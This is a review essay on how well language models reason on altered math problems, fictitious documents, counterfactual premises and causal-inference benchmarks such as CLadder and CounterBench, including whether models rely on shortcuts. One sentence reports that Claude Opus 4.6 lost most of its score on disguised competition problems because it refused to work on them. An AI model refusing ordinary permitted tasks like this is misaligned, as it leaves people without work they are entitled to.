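In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed the stories in math problems but kept the numbers. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumor, with the same calculation and the same answer. Across twelve models, accuracy fell by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a plain paraphrase and 2.4 for the new names and numbers of *GSM-Symbolic*. Changing the story as well as the names and numbers lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. More reasoning helped only slightly in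 the two models tested at two levels of effort. GPT-5 lost 3.4 points on the new stories with minimal effort and 2.6 with medium effort, and GPT-5.1 lost 4.7 and 4.5.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an unfamiliar story. Singh and colleagues discarded many of the rewrites that three older models all solved, because such rewrites might be too easy. If models share weaknesses, the rewrites that remain will be harder than average for newer models too. In the strictest setting, where they discarded every such rewrite, the average relative drop reached about 28% for new stories combined with other changes.

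Some rewrites also added a step. One version of a problem gives the amount a shopper with $1,100 has left as $11, while a harder version gives it as 1% of her money. Other rewrites made the problem easier. An original question about a worker's pay in April leaves the number of working weeks unclear, and its rewrite specifies four. A few faulty rewrites also provided some direct evidence of memory, because models gave the original answer even though it no longer followed from the numbers.

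In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. They used 13 reversible changes, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem back and forth across a grid, and nearly always told the model how to undo them. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average at its highest reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Nemotron-7B, a small reasoning model with downloadable weights, lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to work on the disguised prompts.

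A model that decodes the text can still recall the answer to the original problem, so these drops measure decoding more than memory. They also show how much the leading models have improved since GPT-4 struggled with base-9 sums. GPT-5.4 can usually carry out a long mechanical procedure and then solve a competition problem.

### Real documents and invented ones

Word problems need little outside knowledge, so they are poor tests of its influence. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects such as the Apollo program. They marked the people, places, organizations, dates and numbers in each document and replaced them with invented ones of the same type, producing ten fictitious versions per document.

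Rules keep each version coherent. If the original reports 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order. New values stay close to the old ones, which prevents implausible values, such as a lifespan of 800 years, and avoids the large numbers that complicated *GSM-Symbolic*. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction.

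Each document has twelve questions. Some ask for a fact stated in the text, and the rest require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. In one fictitious document, Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and the Sovereign Pact Stability Council forms in 1949. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 when asked how many years passed between the two events. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from the same family, correctly answered 11.

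Replacing the names and numbers changes the correct answer for a third of the questions and leaves it the same for another third. The remaining third ask for something the document doesn't contain, so the model should decline to answer.

The researchers tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and instructed them to answer in one line with no explanation. Reasoning models could still reason before answering, but the two GPT-OSS models ran at low reasoning effort.

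When the answer changed, all nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Inference questions suffered most, with drops of 7.4 to 15.7 points. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models showed a significant drop. Averaging the published figures over the nine models, and including the questions that only require finding a stated fact, gives a fuller picture:

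| Average change on fictitious documents | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | −7.2 points | −2.1 points |
| Finding a stated fact | −5.5 points | −1.5 points |

Most of the drop seems to come from having to give a new answer rather than from having to reason. When the answer changed, models lost 5.5 points even on questions whose answer was written in the document, and reasoning added less than two points. One explanation is that models can usually fall back on stored knowledge when they misread a text. A model that misreads a passage about Apollo 11 may still give the right date, but it can't do this for an invented mission. Another is that unfamiliar names and numbers are harder for models to reproduce. Models also differ in how much reasoning adds to the drop. GPT-OSS-120B lost about as much on finding facts (7.8 points) as on reasoning (8.0),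 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on finding facts and 7.8 on reasoning.

The models rarely recited the original answers. Of their wrong answers to reasoning questions whose answer had changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the answer from the original document. Invented names might not have triggered the old memories, so the researchers also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%, so these models rarely made the equivalent of the "Friday" mistake in an eight-day week. But this measure detects memory only when it leads a model to the old answer. It can't detect memory that helped a model on the original documents, because losing that help can produce any kind of wrong answer.

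Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the gap was larger for documents whose names appear more often in the training text, as one might expect if memory produced it. They found no clear relationship for OLMo-3-7B-Think (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). This is only weak evidence against memory as the cause, because nearly all the documents are about famous subjects and even the rarer names may be familiar.

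Six of the seven models tested scored 0.4 to 0.9 points lower when only some of the names and numbers in the documents were replaced than when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 95.7% on the original documents, 91.9% with 80% of the names and numbers replaced, and 92.3% with all of them replaced. A partly altered document makes false statements about real things, so a model's stored knowledge can contradict the text as well as fail to help. This conflict might explain the lower scores, but the differences are too small to establish that.

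Longer reasoning raised scores without closing the gap. GPT-OSS-20B did best at medium effort on both kinds of document:

| Reasoning effort | Original documents | Fictitious documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 points |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 points |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 points |

The differences between the gaps are not statistically significant. The pattern is similar for the two OLMo models. On reasoning questions, the Think version beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on the original documents and 12.6 on the fictitious ones.

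These gaps look small because they cover all twelve kinds of question and the models rarely failed, but they are larger relative to the models' error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 4.3% of the time on the original documents and 7.7% on the fictitious ones, so someone who judged it by its performance on famous subjects would underestimate its error rate on an unfamiliar company's records by almost half.

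### Premises that contradict known facts

When a test asks about an invented entity, the model has no stored knowledge of that entity to rely on. "What if" questions usually pose a false premise about a real thing instead, so the model still has its knowledge of that thing, but the premise makes part of it misleading.

Early models sometimes seemed to handle such premises well for a superficial reason. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested GPT-3 and four smaller models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two possible words, so the models had no chance to reason first. One item supposes that cats were vegetarians and then describes what families would feed them. Across a large set of such items, GPT-3 preferred the word that fit the premise (here, "cabbages") to the realistic one ("fish") 71% of the time. When the first sentence instead gave the real fact,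 such as that cats are carnivores, it preferred words like "cabbages" only 2.5% of the time.

That result could come from reasoning about the premise, or from the word "vegetarians" making "cabbages" more likely whatever the sentences mean. To separate the two, the researchers kept the premise but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct. RoBERTa still preferred the "cabbages" type of answer 57% of the time, down from 61%, and MPNet 58%, down from 67%. Only GPT-3 changed substantially, to 28%, and on a smaller set of hand-written items it still preferred the wrong word 56% of the time. Most of these models were continuing the text by association with a single word.

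Logic puzzles test the same ability without relying on a single word. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, asked 11 models whether a conclusion followed from its premises and told them to ignore whether the premises were true. Reasoning step by step, the models judged valid arguments across six datasets correctly 72% of the time when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% of the time when it didn't.

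The gap averaged 14 points but varied widely between datasets and models. It averaged only about 4 points on the researchers' own dataset, which balances true and false conclusions, and 27 on a set of syllogisms. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B recognized 96.5% of the valid syllogisms with believable conclusions but only 49.3% of those with unbelievable ones. The two reasoning models in the study had almost no gap on the syllogisms. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% on both kinds, and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6% and 97.6%. Both had wider gaps on some other datasets, but there the researchers used models to sort conclusions by believability, and the believable and unbelievable groups may have differed in difficulty.

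Their remedy, "Flag & Reason", uses two prompts. The first asks whether the conclusion is factually correct, and the second, in the same conversation, asks whether it follows from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. GPT-4o's score on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8%, so it must already have been able to judge those arguments. Putting both questions in one prompt gave no benefit. But with the two-prompt method, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.5% to 84.1% on the full set of syllogisms, and the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on four of the six datasets.

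In a syllogism, the prompt contains everything the model needs, but most "what if" questions also require stored knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates this with a two-hop question, which requires linking two facts: if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

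The model can fail in two ways. In *context-ignoring*, it disregards the premise and answers "France". In *context-overfitting*, it applies the premise to a question the premise doesn't affect. For example, it might say that the Eiffel Tower would be in Canada if New York were in Canada. A test with only relevant premises would not detect context-overfitting, because a model could score well by always repeating the country in the prompt.

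GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with extended reasoning) answered yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. When the premise repeated a familiar fact, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, the models scored at least 90%. They also did well when the premise was irrelevant, and GPT-5 was almost perfect. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored 60% to 75% on questions like whether rain improves Timmy's health. When the premise contradicted a familiar fact, they scored close to 50%.

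Some of the questions are unclear, which makes the last result less alarming. In one, the model must assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is presumably yes, since cacti grow in deserts, but a sensible person might object that so much rain would rot them. A language model generated the events, and the researchers report no human scores. The models scored near 50%, but if the premise reversed the answer to every question, a model that always ignored it would score close to zero. The models probably followed some premises and rejected others, which is roughly what people would do if nobody had told them which facts to hold fixed.

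After fine-tuning (further training) on 160 examples with worked reasoning, GPT-4o scored about 90% when the premise added something new but improved only marginally when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B became worse at disregarding irrelevant premises after fine-tuning.

To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with one altered fact. The models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named. This answer is correct when the premise changes the second link in the chain, as in the Eiffel Tower question, but wrong when the premise is irrelevant. The models never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training examples. But when the researchers included counterfactual questions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100%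 even on the hardest type. The design of the models therefore did not prevent them from learning when a premise applies, at least in this small invented world.

### How much of a drop is lost memory?

Training the same model twice, with and without the test material, would measure the benefit of memory most directly. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes such a comparison for a late stage of training. Removing test material lowered scores substantially on some tests, including the reading test DROP, but made no difference on others. But the developers also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's practice examples, so the model may have lost useful practice as well as memorized answers.

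When Singh and colleagues rewrote problems from three tests, scores fell most on the oldest, which models have had the most opportunity to see. The drop averaged 5% for a test released in 2022 and was negligible for one from mid-2024, and there was no drop for one from November 2025. Memory would produce this pattern, although the tests also cover different skills.

Joishy and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of memory from those of difficult text. They replaced the nouns in their syllogisms with random strings, so that "cat" might become "nsjf". Models did best with believable content, worse with nonsense and worst with unbelievable content. The drop from believable to nonsense could occur because the models can no longer use stored knowledge or because the strings are awkward. The further drop from nonsense to unbelievable must come largely from stored knowledge interfering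 with the argument, since the unbelievable versions use ordinary words.

The share of the drop due to memory therefore varies by test. For recent models on rewritten school mathematics, added difficulty and the selection of hard rewrites probably explain more than half of the drop, since a paraphrase that only hides the familiar wording accounts for about one point of the four lost. Memory probably matters more for documents about famous subjects. If the two points lost on unchanged answers come from reading an unfamiliar document, about five of the seven points lost on changed answers remain, and these reflect both lost knowledge and the awkwardness of the new answers. With false premises, the larger problem is that models fail to set aside knowledge they still have. Reasoning models have nearly overcome this on syllogisms, but GPT-5's results suggest that they still have trouble when they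 must also decide which of their other beliefs the premise changes.

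## Formal questions about cause and effect

People can disagree about which other facts to hold fixed when a premise is about Paris or heavy rain. Researchers can avoid this disagreement by writing down a causal model first and deriving the question from it, so that the answer can be calculated. Software can then generate thousands of new questions, so memorized answers should be of no use. One of the most widely used tests of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023.

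### How CLadder makes a question

CLadder's software chooses a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), a question type and a set of probabilities. It calculates the answer from these, then turns them into a short story that ends in a yes-or-no question. The ten question types cover all three rungs of causation. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) gives an example in which talent and hard work both affect whether a student gets into an elite institution. Among admitted students, the correlation between talent and hard work is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects being hard-working among those students.

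The answer is no, because neither quality causes the other. A student of modest talent who got in probably worked hard, so talent and hard work are negatively correlated among admitted students even if they are unrelated among applicants. Statisticians call admission a collider because both qualities affect it. A model that treats the −0.66 as an effect has mistaken an association for the result of an intervention.

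Jin and colleagues also included questions that control for memorization. Some swap in an unrelated variable, so that the shape of someone's ears affects the tar in their lungs. Others use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet".

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62.0% of CLadder's 10,112 questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. It reached 70.4% with CausalCoT, a prompt with instructions to write out the graph, identify the type of question and then calculate. With that prompt, it scored 62% on the counterfactual questions. In a later study, three graduate students scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

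Reasoning models have since closed most of the gap. Vamosi and Forkert ran two of them, each with 32 billion parameters, on the whole set. Qwen3 scored 84.2% overall but only 71.5% on counterfactual questions, and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% overall and 67.9% on counterfactual questions. Larger models do better. At medium reasoning effort, on 9,866 newly generated questions, GPT-5.2 scored 91.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.5 94.7%. With reasoning switched off, the same three models scored between 76% and 84%.

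### Questions that give away their answers

The scores on new questions come from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They argue that such scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. A model can't answer new questions from memory, but it can still score well if it has learned the patterns in questions written by the same software.

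They found several such patterns. Many questions about an average treatment effect, meaning the effect of imposing a treatment on everyone, first give the chance of the outcome without the treatment and then the chance with it. If those figures are 40% and 60%, and the question is whether the treatment increases the chance, the answer is almost always yes. Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but the first two and the word "increase" or "decrease" are nearly always enough to find the answer.

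The question about talent and effort is even easier to answer without causal reasoning, because CLadder sets the answer to every question of that type by its wording alone. The answer is no if the question is whether one thing affects the other, and yes if it is whether one thing does *not* affect the other. The software calculates the correlation of −0.66 and includes it in the story, but doesn't use it to determine the answer.

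To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many simple decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words such as "increase" or "not" appeared. None of the inputs described the causal graph, but the forest still answered 86.8% of held-out questions correctly, which is better than Qwen3 did on the original set.

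Language models can learn the patterns too. Four models with downloadable weights scored between 52% and 64% before training on CLadder. After training on 2,000 of its questions, they all exceeded 80%, and after 16,000, they all exceeded 94%. Copies of CLadder are widely available online, so recent models were probably trained on some of it.

In one of the audit's experiments, Clarke and colleagues deleted information that a formal calculation needs. When they removed the causal graph, the background conditions, or both, accuracy across five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In harsher tests, they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance rather than dropping to 50% as they had expected.

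They also deleted single tokens from questions about overall probabilities and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. Accuracy on one question about hard-working people fell from 100% to about 0% when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On an almost identical question with different variable names, GPT-5.2 was right only 8% of the time with the original wording, and deleting any one of several tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

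### Do reasoning models use the shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues consider it most likely that leading models score well by exploiting superficial patterns learned from CLadder's data. But a shortcut that exists is not necessarily one that a model uses. Their scores for each type of question allow a check, because a model that relied on the same patterns as the random forest should succeed and fail in the same places:

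| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias (talent and effort) | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
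| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The forest does no better than guessing on counterfactuals with fixed rules, which ask whether something would still have happened if one of its causes had not. Both reasoning models get more than 93% of these right. Some subtler pattern might explain their scores, but the patterns the forest used can't. Collider questions are also evidence against pattern matching. A model that had learned the patterns in CLadder should find these questions the easiest, since it only has to look for the word "not", yet GPT-5.6 Sol gets 30% of them wrong. That is a poor result for a causal reasoner too, so neither pattern matching nor causal reasoning explains it.

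In CLadder's easy version, the effects in each ordinary story always run in the same direction, and the hard version reverses them. A model that had only learned which answer goes with which story would do well on one version and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy version, 94.5% on the hard version, and 94.1% on questions with invented words.

The deletion experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, because a sensible reader could fill in much of what is missing. If a question gives the chance of tar deposits with and without smoking, and the chance of cancer with and without tar, the graph is easy to guess. CLadder also asks only for the direction of an effect, not its size. In the simplest graphs, where nothing influences who gets the treatment, comparing the probability of the outcome with and without treatment is the correct causal calculation.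 The same comparison can also give the right direction in more complicated graphs. In the central bank example, the raw recession rates are misleading, but a question that began with the risk of recession in a bad economy, with and without a cut, would reveal the direction, because a cut lowers the risk in either state of the economy.

We also shouldn't expect accuracy to fall to 50% when one probability is missing. Suppose the two probabilities in a comparison could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and a reader sees only that the second is 80%. The best guess is that the first is lower, which will be right 80% of the time. Averaged over all possible values, such guesses are right 75% of the time, even if the reader knows nothing about CLadder. Some questions can be answered without the numbers. If talent and effort affect only admission, forcing a student to work harder cannot change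 her talent. Clarke and colleagues list this inference among the shortcuts, but a correct causal analysis would reach the same conclusion.

Removing every probability is a stronger test, because the model can then use only stored knowledge, the graph or the wording. Even so, a model that scores above chance may be guessing sensibly rather than exploiting patterns in how the questions were generated. A careful analyst would call the question unanswerable, but that answer earns no credit on a yes-or-no test. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes a related criticism of CLadder: each question supplies the graph and the numbers, so the test never measures whether a model can judge that the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion.

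The single-token results are harder to dismiss, because no sound method of calculation depends on the word "hard", but they seem to come from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. In that mode, the model answered 74.9% of the questions about overall probabilities correctly, compared with 99.1% at medium reasoning effort. The experiment therefore shows how fragile the model's immediate answers are, and the same test on a reasoning model would be more informative.

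The audit establishes that a high CLadder score alone doesn't show formal causal reasoning, since a program with no representation of the graph can reach 87%. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping future question generators private, or at least comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. Their stronger claim, that the leading models use the shortcuts, fits the models' immediate answers better than their answers after reasoning.

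### New questions and longer chains

If models' scores on CLadder depend on patterns particular to that test, they should fall on questions from another source. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) altered existing tests, including CLadder, by translating each question into a symbolic form such as computer code, changing it and recalculating the answer. Some changes only added irrelevant information, while others added an assumption that overrode an earlier statement. GPT, Llama and Phi models did worse as the changes demanded more reasoning. Part of this drop may reflect greater difficulty, because the overriding assumptions also added a step.

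Haoang Chi and colleagues took another approach, building CausalProbe-2024 from news articles published after the models they tested had finished training. They concluded that language models were limited to the lowest level of causal reasoning, according to *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026).

The audit itself used CounterBench, a set of 1,200 questions that Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote with invented words and chains of five to nine events. Half of the answers are yes. One question sets out these rules:

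- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog happens if Druk does *not*, and Plog causes Skrim.
- Zimb happens if either Skrim or Druk does.
- Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox.

The correct answer to "Would Wrox happen without Nuv and Splee?" is yes. Without Nuv there is no Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog. Plog causes Skrim, which leads in turn to Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. In a printed response to the CausalCoT prompt, the model drew the graph but missed the "not" in the rule that Plog happens if Druk does not. It reasoned that without Druk there would be no Plog, and therefore none of the later events, including Wrox. Removing a cause usually removes its effects, so this wrong answer resembles a continuation based on association.

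Clarke and colleagues tested commercial models on a version of CounterBench, and all of them scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, as well as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were each tested with and without reasoning. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalize.

The prompt offers another explanation. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, and the results of Chen and colleagues show how much the prompt matters on these questions:

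| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

None of the models tested is a reasoning model. In four of the five categories, GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt gave the same answer to every question. The researchers' own prompt, CoIn, instructed the models to extract the rules, infer what must already have been true, make the change, work forward one event at a time and check the result. These steps resemble Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. CoIn also included worked examples, which may account for some of its advantage over CausalCoT.

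A one-word prompt explains the chance-level scores of models that answer immediately. It doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with medium reasoning, since that model could work through the chain before replying. GPT-5.5 also scored 94.0% on CLadder's version of the same kind of question. Longer chains are unlikely to be too hard for it, given that GPT-4o reached 89% with a better prompt. Some feature of the test setup more likely explains why models of such different ability failed identically.

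CounterBench also has shortcuts. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on it, higher than any CausalCoT score in the table. This is surprising because the forest scored at chance on CLadder's closest equivalent. CoIn's 90% is much less impressive against a baseline of 79% than against 50%. Two doctoral students trained in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, which took them four hours.

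### Replacing "smoking" with X1

Yu and Zhou suspect the variables' names rather than the patterns in question writing identified in the audit. A model might answer that smoking increases the risk of cancer because that claim is common in its training data, without using the probabilities in the question. To test this, they replaced the names in CLadder with symbols, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, and left the numbers unchanged. A model that calculates from the numbers should do just as well afterwards.

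They tested five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine large ones, including Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. All fourteen had to answer at once. Besides CLadder, Yu and Zhou used CRASS, a multiple-choice test of everyday counterfactuals, and e-CARE, which tests commonsense knowledge of causes and effects:

| Test | Small models, names | Small models, symbols | Large models, names | Large models, symbols |
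|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, association | 50.8% | 51.2% | | |
| CLadder, intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CLadder, counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | | |
| CRASS | 74.8% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

(The small models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to everything.)

Replacing the names in CLadder's intervention questions with symbols lowered scores most for stories about familiar causes, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). The small models' scores barely changed when the symbols replaced invented words. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models' scores had depended on familiar names rather than on the causal structure.

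Several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The researchers argue that if symbols simply made questions harder to read, scores would have fallen on the association questions too. But the small models scored 51% on those with the names in place, which is about chance, so their scores had little room to fall. The same problem affects the questions with invented words, where two of the five small models gave the same answer to at least 92% of the intervention questions and the other three were already near chance.

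The big drops on CRASS and e-CARE have a simpler explanation. These tests require knowledge of the world, which can't be applied once the nouns are removed. Because the tests have no underlying causal model, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. "The glass falls onto tile" would become "the X1 falls onto X2", and nobody could say whether X1 breaks.

The renaming also damaged some of the CLadder questions. In one printed example, the premises replace freckles with X3, but the question asks about X2. In another, the premises still describe people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar, but in these examples the question no longer matches its premises. They chose these examples because the model's confidence fell most on them, so such faults may be less common in the full set.

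The drop on CLadder was largest for questions about average treatment effects, where the small models fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Clarke and colleagues found these questions easy to answer by comparing two numbers. That comparison doesn't use the names, so a model that relied on it would have lost no accuracy. The small models must have based some of their answers on something else, probably the names.

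One of the printed examples separates the two shortcuts. Of the patients assigned a drug, 76% have low cholesterol, compared with 71% of the others. CLadder has swapped an unrelated variable, having a sister, into the story, and 8% of the assigned patients have one, compared with 48% of the others. Does having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? If assignment can affect cholesterol only by way of sisters, the effect of having one is

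(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125,

so the answer is no. Comparing the first two numbers would suggest yes. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" with 99% confidence when it saw the names and "yes" with 55% confidence when it saw symbols. Its first answer is correct, but it is also what anyone would say who thought sisters had nothing to do with cholesterol. The second is what the number shortcut would give. In the other two examples, however, the model abandoned an answer that the number shortcut would have supported, so it wasn't using that shortcut consistently either.

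The main limitation of *Caliper* is that its fourteen models could not write out any reasoning. Yu and Zhou ran DeepSeek-R1 separately. Its drops on CLadder (3.2 points) and CRASS (15.7) were about half the large models' averages, but its drop on e-CARE (15.1) was only slightly smaller than their average of 18. About a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou also gave the small models the CausalCoT prompt but cut the responses off at 256 tokens, and nearly half contained no yes-or-no answer. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, the audit found practically no difference between ordinary and invented words. On CLadder, familiar names therefore seem to matter mainly when a model has to answer immediately.

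Even then, a model may have abilities that it isn't using. Qwen2.5-14B scored 55.4% on the intervention questions with symbols. Five solved examples raised its score to 72.2%, above the 64.0% it scored with names and no examples. GPT-4 also improved on base-8 sums after seeing one solution. But five examples might also be enough to reveal that the answer depends on which of two numbers is larger, so Qwen's improvement doesn't show which method it used.

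### Similar questions with opposite answers

Researchers can also design a test so that relying on similar wording leads to the wrong answer. For *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of questions about the same events. In one pair, the questions are whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no) and whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). They trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. Other pairs reverse the pattern, so the form of the question doesn't reveal the answer. Unlike CLadder, *CausalFlip* gives no graph or probabilities, so answering this pair requires knowledge of how monsoons work.

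The model was Llama 3.2 3B, which is small and not a reasoning model. The researchers trained it in three ways:

| Training | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning, gradually withdrawn | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The score of 52% after answer-only training suggests that the model learned very little, rather than the wrong association. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to a reliance on wording, but a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would have been wrong almost every time, because that answer is always the opposite of the correct one.

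Training on written reasoning clearly helped, but it is less certain how the model used that reasoning. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by 16 points on average. It fell by only 9 points for the model trained with the reasoning gradually removed. The irrelevant sentences did not change the causal problems, so at least part of the gain depended on the form of the reasoning text.

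### Right formulas marked wrong

Most of these criticisms suggest that models' scores are too high, but strict marking can also make scores too low. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to write the formula that answers a CLadder question. Two formulas can look different and still be equivalent. For example, P(Y | do(X), Z) equals P(Y | X, Z) if Z accounts for all of the association between X and Y except X's effect on Y. A marker that compares only the text of the formulas would treat one of them as a mistake.

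The researchers wrote a program that searches for a valid derivation from one formula to the other. With it, the share of formulas marked correct rose from 58% to 94% for Mistral 7B and from 57% to 73% for the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B. The other two models gained only 2 and 4 points. CLadder's usual scores come from yes-or-no answers, which have no alternative forms, so these gains don't mean that those scores are too low.

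The corrected marks help locate the models' weakness. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct formula 90% of the time, according to He and colleagues, but answered only 55.7% of the yes-or-no questions correctly in the audit. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and different sets of questions. But it fits Yang and colleagues' finding, from testing each stage of counterfactual reasoning separately, that models were better at identifying the causal structure than at working out what followed from it.

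## Rewriting stories and answering open what-if questions

When people ask "what if", they describe a situation in ordinary prose, change something and expect a story or an explanation. They rarely supply a causal model. Many replies may be acceptable, and none contains a number or a yes-or-no answer to check.

### Counting shared words

Work on this problem began with TimeTravel, a set of 29,849 rewritten stories that Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. In each five-sentence story, the first sentence sets the scene, the second adds an event and the last three give the ending. One crowdworker wrote an alternative second sentence, and another changed the ending as little as possible to fit it. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape. In the rewritten version, he decides to be a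 werewolf and gets a brown sweater instead.

The instruction to change as little as possible makes this a test of causal reasoning, because the writer has to decide which later events would have happened anyway. Continuing freely from the new sentence would not require that decision.

The standard score for generated text was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with answers written by people. Qin and colleagues checked it on 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, early OpenAI models that could not reason before answering. They also asked people to rate, on a three-point scale, how well each ending respected the changed event:

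| Author of the ending | BLEU | Respects the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, trained on human rewrites | 80.1 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 (medium), trained on human rewrites | 76.6 | 1.82 |
| GPT-2 (medium), no extra training | 1.5 | 2.05 |
| People | 65.1 | 2.52 |

Of the 14 models, the one with the highest BLEU score got the lowest human rating. Across 800 endings, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings was −0.18.

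People leave most of an ending alone when they rewrite it, so a model can match most of their words by copying the original. BLEU gives no extra weight to the few words that show the consequences of the new premise. In one story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer game, apologizes and plays the best game of his life. The altered premise has him take up the guitar. The trained GPT-2 wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologized to "the other person" and played the best song of his life. The untrained version, which was not given the original ending, put him in a touring band, an associational continuation that keeps nothing of the original plot. Neither version identified which events depended on soccer.

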